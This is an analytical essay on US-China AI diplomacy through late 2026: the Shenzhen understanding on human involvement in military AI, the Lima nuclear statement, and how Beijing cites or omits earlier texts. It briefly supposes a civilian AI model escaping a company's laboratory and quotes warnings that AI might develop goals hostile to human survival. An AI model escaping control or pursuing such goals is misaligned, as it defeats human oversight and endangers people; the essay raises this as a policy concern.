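Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, two years and three days after the Lima statement. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". According to The Straits Times, he added that SI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements and thought competition between the two countries would not affect it.

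Bessent's phrases set different limits. "Any military decisions" would cover the automatic guns that some warships use to shoot down missiles, when there is almost no time for a human to approve each shot. "Major" actions and operations might exclude those guns, but he did not define "major". He also did not say what a person must do to be "involved". The word covers an officer who approves a target list without reading it, though few people would call that control.

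VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. China's state news agency Xinhua, as quoted by Rediff (2026), instead reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should cooperate to head off security risks from AI and to keep the technology "under human control". This passage contains no limit on armed forces and does not indicate that Trump accepted Xi's proposal.

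Xi's sentence goes further in some ways than the rule Bessent described, and it is closer to the concern about control in the Bletchley Declaration. Keeping AI under human control could apply to a civilian model that escapes from a company's laboratory, which a rule about military operations does not cover. The two accounts are compatible, and the presidents may well have discussed both points. But the only evidence is one American official's account of the point about military decisions and a remark about control of AI in general that Beijing attributes to Xi.

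The Shenzhen understanding between Trump and Xi therefore covers more than the Lima statement by Biden and Xi, but it is weaker in form. The Lima statement dealt only with nuclear weapons, but both governments published it within a day in nearly identical words. The Shenzhen understanding also covers conventional forces, according to Bessent, which matters because armies are far more likely to automate conventional operations than a nuclear launch. Beijing has a reason to be vague about this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an adversary. He supported the understanding but wanted clear limits on which decisions humans must make, because commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

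Liao also noted that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Without them, officials will struggle to decide which operations count as major or how much time a commander needs to judge an AI recommendation.

### The sentence from 1985

On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did put a commitment on nuclear weapons in writing. The Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the text, which has four points. The first three cover reform of the UN, supplies of refined oil and the limits of the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the three presidents "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration does not mention AI.

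Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev put that sentence in a joint statement in Geneva in November 1985. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France issued it together in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and its leaders later made nuclear threats over the war. Putin still reaffirmed the sentence in Shenzhen, so it has lasted but has done little to restrain nuclear threats.

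Part of the explanation is that the sentence only expresses a belief about nuclear war and does not require any government to give up a weapon, change a plan or admit an inspector. A government that refused to repeat it would have to explain why it thought a nuclear war could be won. The sentence also fits the doctrine of deterrence, under which governments keep nuclear weapons to prevent a war. The United States, Britain and France described the purpose of nuclear weapons in roughly those terms in their UN statement of October 2025.

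The Lima sentence requires almost as little as the 1985 sentence, at least from Washington, so that alone doesn't explain why Trump and Xi repeated only the older one. The 1985 sentence began in a joint text, so later leaders could copy its wording without negotiating. Its American author was a Republican, and presidents of both parties have since used it, so Trump could reaffirm it without crediting Biden. It had also gained more signatories over the years. The Lima sentence appeared once, in two separate readouts of Xi's last meeting with Biden, who was about to leave office.

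Russia's presence in Shenzhen may have mattered too. Russia had voted against resolution 80/23 because it wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the subject among themselves before the General Assembly did. In December 2024 it had also opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, since international law does not define them. But in its report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia promised that human judgement would play a "decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons. The three governments' positions are close enough that they could agree on a common sentence if they wanted to, and the dialogue on nuclear risks that they announced in Shenzhen would be a suitable place to negotiate it.

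### Restated or replaced

Using a nuclear weapon is a major military operation by any definition. If Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that a human must be involved in all major military operations, they accepted a human role in every nuclear launch, and to that extent they restated what Biden and Xi had affirmed in Lima. Both understandings came from the presidents themselves, so the Shenzhen one has no less authority.

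The wording supports this view much less. Bessent spoke of "involvement", whereas the Lima readouts refer to "control". In his reported remarks, he did not mention nuclear weapons or the 2024 statement, and the trilateral declaration, which did deal with nuclear risk, reused a different sentence. Nothing in the reports from Shenzhen indicates that the two countries had reached an earlier understanding on the subject.

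Only one government has described the Shenzhen understanding, so it cannot yet replace the Lima statement, which neither side has disowned. Washington has repeated its own half of the Lima statement twice since 2025, once with its allies and once alone, in wording that covers more of the process. But the statement has gone unused as an understanding with China, even though Trump and Xi had an obvious occasion to repeat it on 19 November.

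If the two governments disagreed about what China had accepted, Washington could point to the Lima sentence in the Chinese foreign ministry's own readout, but it would have only Bessent's interview as evidence that Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to limits on military AI.

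## How Beijing has cited or passed over the earlier texts

Beijing published the Lima sentence in its own readout but is not known to have quoted it to Washington since Trump returned to office. The UN's Global Digital Compact is the only international text from 2024 that China is known to have cited in its main statements on AI since then. Xi has warned several times about losing control of AI, a concern that governments also raised at Bletchley, but he does not refer to the Bletchley Declaration in any of the reported remarks.

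### What Chinese officials have named

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) is China's most detailed statement. A Chinese-hosted conference on AI governance issued it on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own action plan. The Chinese plan twice names the Global Digital Compact and its parent text, the Pact for the Future, and calls on governments to "actively fulfill the commitments" in them. It also asks governments to support the Compact's scientific panel and global dialogue, which the General Assembly set up a month later.

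The plan names neither of the Assembly's 2024 resolutions on AI, but it repeats much of the one China drafted, asking leading AI countries to help others build capacity by training people and setting up joint laboratories. It also calls for a system of risk testing, shared information on AI safety threats and emergency responses, and it came out fourteen months before Beijing and Washington agreed on an incident channel. It does not mention Bletchley, Lima, catastrophic harm or loss of control, though it lists "controllability" among the qualities AI should have.

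The United Nations' *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (2025) shows that China's representative sent the plan to the UN Secretary-General on 30 July and that the UN issued it the next day as General Assembly document A/79/980. Chinese diplomats can therefore cite their own text by a UN document number, though this does not make the plan a UN position.

Two months later Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu spoke in the Security Council debate at which Kratsios rejected global governance of AI. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), he turned almost at once to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles China had announced in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The debate was also an opportunity to remind the Americans that they had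 written the Assembly's first resolution on AI, but whether he did so is unconfirmed. The next day Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, praised the new resolution on the panel and the dialogue as "a significant step forward in global AI governance".

In November 2025 Xi proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the Asia-Pacific summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. A foreign reporter's question, published by Sputnik, suggests that China had founded it by September 2026. The reporter referred to an international body for AI cooperation that China had recently set up.

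The table lists these statements alongside those that followed the three 2026 summits. "Unconfirmed" means that the speech or paper may refer to an earlier text.

| Date | Statement | Texts of 2023–2024 named | Relevant wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Pact for the Future and Global Digital Compact; not Bletchley, the two UN resolutions or Lima | "actively fulfill the commitments" |
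| 24 September 2025 | Ma Zhaoxu in the Security Council | China's own 2023 Initiative; others unconfirmed | The world needs "a consensus on the global governance of AI" |
| November 2025 | Xi's speech in Gyeongju | Unconfirmed | Proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization |
| November 2025 | White paper on arms control | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 14 May 2026 | Readout of the Beijing summit | None | AI not mentioned |
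| 19 May 2026 | Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun on the new dialogue | None in his reported answer | "two leading AI powers" |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference | Unconfirmed | "forestall loss of control" |
| 24 September 2026 | Readout of the White House talks | None in Xi's remarks on AI | "AI must be kept under human control" |
| 19 November 2026 | Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting | None | AI "always remains under human control" |

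Chinese ministries, embassies and UN delegations publish much more than the documents discussed here, much of it only in Chinese, so one of them may have cited Bletchley or Lima elsewhere. The arms control white paper is the most likely place for a reference to Lima, because the Lima sentence concerns nuclear weapons. The Action Plan deals with AI and global development, so few drafters would have put a bilateral nuclear understanding in it.

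The earlier commitments that Beijing invokes are among those the Trump administration likes least. The administration objects to both of the bodies that came out of the Compact, which makes it an awkward precedent to use with Washington. The Action Plan also supports the UN's 2030 Agenda, which American delegates now refuse to reaffirm.

### Human control without a source

In May, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published Beijing's first summit statement of the year, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). It covered Taiwan, trade, tourism and the war in Ukraine but did not mention AI, although the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on it. Five days later, Guo confirmed the agreement and told reporters that the two countries needed to work together on AI development and governance, according to Xinhua.

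Xi then took up the subject himself, warning in June of a "loss of control" of AI, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. At the World AI Conference in July he called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes the speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American group that wants governments to coordinate on the dangers of advanced AI, and it selected statements that show China's willingness to do so.

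Xi raised human control directly with Trump in September. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of the White House talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), includes a full paragraph on AI. In it, Xi said the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and should jointly prevent misuse. "Continue" might allude to Geneva, but the trade teams had discussed AI that same week, and he more probably meant those talks. He repeated the point about human control in Shenzhen, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

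Xi's remarks are plainer than the Bletchley Declaration, which never uses the phrase "loss of control". An American negotiator who wants to show that Beijing takes the danger seriously would do better to quote Xi than Bletchley. But Xi spoke only for China, so his speeches would not help a Chinese negotiator, who would need to show that Washington had accepted something.

Xi's wording about human control also has a Chinese source. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 already called for ensuring that AI always remains under human control, so he did not need to borrow the idea from Britain's summit or his meeting with Biden. Beijing still circulates the Initiative. In November 2025 it sent the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development a paper on AI that opens with the Initiative's text (China, 2025).

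The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, has gone further than Xi. In mid-November 2026 it warned that during an "intelligence explosion", a runaway improvement in AI capabilities, AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Some readers may take the warning as the journal's opinion rather than a change in policy, and *Qiushi* did not call for slower development. Still, its concern about AI's goals is close to what governments at Bletchley meant by "alignment with human intent".

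Other Chinese officials worry about different things. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on 13 September that did not mention human extinction. Thorbecke, in *AI armageddon looks different from China*, summarised Chen's main fears as deepfakes and influence operations that could upset social stability, followed by cyberattacks. The Bletchley Declaration also covers these risks, and Beijing could cite its text on disinformation against Washington, which has dropped the subject.

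Both governments have raised the problem of controlling AI, a concern they shared in 2023, in connection with their new talks. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports Bessent as saying that the talks could cover responses to uncontrollable autonomous agents. Neither government has pointed out that both once endorsed a text about this problem.

### Complaints without a broken promise

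No Chinese official is known to have told Washington since January 2025 that it was breaking an earlier commitment on AI. The best opportunity came in February 2026, when the United States voted against appointing the scientific panel. Beijing had urged governments months earlier to honour the Compact that called for the panel, but China's delegate spoke about capacity building instead.

Beijing complains most readily about chips. In July 2024, Ambassador Fu Cong came close to accusing Washington of bad faith when he used the resolution it had just co-sponsored to argue against American sanctions, but Biden was still president. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)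 reported the objections and quoted He Weiwen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, who asked Washington to correct the "negative factors" it had introduced. The article did not mention the resolution, on which Fu had based a similar argument two years earlier.

The foreign ministry also criticised Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in September 2026. He had proposed that the United States and its partners keep democracies' lead over autocracies as large as possible, to leave room for slower development. According to CBS News, the ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the global governance of AI. The ministry did not connect this complaint about an American company's rhetoric to anything the American government had promised.

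It is unconfirmed how Chinese state media presented the American refusal to sign the Paris statement in February 2025. They could not easily have called it a broken promise, because Washington had never promised to endorse whatever text the next summit produced. It would have been easier to point out that China had signed and the United States had not. Later official remarks are closer to that contrast. Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) reports that in June 2026 spokeswoman Mao Ning told reporters that AI was "not the exclusive domain of major countries" and invited the world to that year's conference in Shanghai.

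Accusing Washington would also expose Beijing to criticism, since an American official could point to texts that China itself did not join, including the Seoul statement on control and the 2024 text on military AI.

### Why the earlier texts go unmentioned

Beijing's preference for the UN over invitation-only summits would explain why it cites the Compact and passes over Bletchley. Guo's insistence in September that the UN should remain the main channel matches the wording of the Action Plan fourteen months earlier, so the position does not seem to depend on relations with Washington. But China also endorsed the declarations from Paris and New Delhi, which came from the same series of summits as Bletchley, so it has no objection in principle to such texts. The preference also does not explain why the Action Plan omits the two UN resolutions. The Compact may have been more useful in July 2025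 because its promise of a panel and a dialogue had not yet been carried out.

China's wish to promote its own initiatives fits more of the evidence. Ma began with the Initiative in the Security Council, the UN commission received its text, and Xi has proposed a new organisation. At the summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi in September 2026, Xi asked for a "consensus-based" framework, which Thorbecke took to mean that the United States should not decide the rules alone. A declaration that Britain drafted for its own summit does little to support that argument, even though China endorsed it. But self-promotion alone would not explain why the Action Plan names neither the Initiative nor the 2024 resolution that Beijing drafted itself.

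Beijing's reluctance to embarrass Trump shows most clearly in how it handled his new name for AI. After the White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", a Chinese journalist asked the foreign ministry what it thought. According to the text published by China Central Television, the ministry replied that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, and that all sides could seek consensus as the technology developed. Trump had written that Xi "seemed to like" the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* noted that China had neither confirmed nor denied this. Since the ministry will not contradict Trump about a word, it is unlikely to remind him of a promise Biden made.

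State media were similarly warm. On 27 September Yuyuan Tantian, an online outlet of China Central Television, wrote that the two countries had to face AI together and guard against its abuse and the loss of control over it, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. The outlet cited Xi's remark that the two powers should develop AI well and manage it well, and compared the task to their joint work on climate change. That comparison is a little surprising, because Trump had ordered the US to withdraw from the Paris Agreement.

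Courtesy is a weaker explanation for the whole period. China left the Bletchley Declaration out of its Action Plan in July 2025, when no AI talks were under way, though trade negotiations may have encouraged similar caution. It also criticised American chip rules within days of the Shenzhen summit. Beijing evidently accepts some friction with Trump when Chinese companies could lose out, and it would gain much less from raising the declaration than from defending them.

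A simpler explanation for the summits is that Beijing is treating Xi's agreements with Trump as the foundation of the relationship, and Biden's meetings with Xi are not part of it. In May Xi asked the two sides to implement the "important common understandings" that he and Trump had reached, and in Shenzhen he called for action on "the consensus reached by the two heads of state". Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that officials should now carry out what the presidents had agreed in Beijing and Washington. For AI, the starting point may be slightly earlier than 2026. According to the Chinese-language American newspaper World Journal, Xi and Trump had already listed AI as a promising field for cooperation when they met in Busan in October 2025.

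This way of counting leaves China's earlier endorsements intact, and it suits Washington, which also prefers to present the talks as new. It may also let the two governments restate some of the old wording under Trump's name. In Shenzhen they agreed to write an action plan for what Beijing calls "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua. Neither government has said whether the plan will cover AI.

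### What Chinese experts remember

Chinese scholars refer to the Biden years much more freely. On the day of the Beijing talks in May, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre CISS, recalled the Geneva meeting as evidence of constructive progress. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), Sun wrote that Geneva had made AI "a standing item in China-U.S. governmental dialogue". That description is generous, since the dialogue met only once, but it shows how an official could present the 2026 talks as a continuation.

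His colleague Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, used the same history to criticise both governments. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) dated the last official dialogue to May 2024 and named the Biden administration. She found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without another, given how fast the technology was moving and how many incidents had involved frontier systems.

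*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, describes the May agreement as a promise to end a two-year freeze. It also credits the Geneva talks with a later agreement, probably the nuclear statement in Lima. Officials have not drawn that connection in public since Trump's return. The connection matters to a negotiator because it would mean that the first dialogue produced agreed language, six months later and at a higher level.

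Even Tsinghua's experts use different words for what happened in May 2026. The organisers of the discussion held there that month had written "resume", the introduction to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), published in June, uses "launch", and Xiao wrote "initiate" in September. The June introduction also follows Guo's statement of 19 May almost sentence for sentence, which suggests that the centre adopts the government's language when it writes in its own name and leaves discussion of the history to individual authors.

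Liu Chong's proposal looks forward and is more specific than anything the two governments have published. He directs research on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. At the end of September 2026, just after the Washington summit, he proposed that the two countries build a shared vocabulary of AI risk before they attempt general rules. The South Korean news agency Newspim, which drew on the South China Morning Post, gives the questions he wanted the two sides to answer in common:

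- how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous autonomy
- which kinds of behaviour by a model count as a security incident
- at what point rising risk should make developers slow or stop training

Liu thought the technology moves too fast for fixed red lines and preferred a system in which governments adjust their response as the risk changes. He thought the two countries could do this without sharing core technology or their models' internal parameters, or adopting the same industrial policy. He meant the system to survive even if their competition worsened. He also wanted stricter supervision of frontier companies, so that a handful of them do not decide how the world governs AI, and asked American firms to take the lead in disclosing risks because many of their best models are closed to outsiders.

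Liu's questions show a practical limit of the earlier texts, since neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Lima sentence defines control. Officials could cite either text to show that both governments once recognised a danger, but they would still have to work out whether a particular laboratory event was an example of it. Liu was asking governments to take up work that the unofficial dialogue in Dubai had already started.

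A researcher close to China's security ministry has asked the two countries to define an incident and to agree on when developers should stop training. Defining an incident is the easiest of his questions to take up, because the incident channel cannot work without a definition. Agreeing on when to stop will be much harder. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that China's government regards calls to slow AI development as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Trump has ruled out slowing development because he fears losing the American lead. Neither government promised in any of the 2023 and 2024 texts to discuss when developers should stop.
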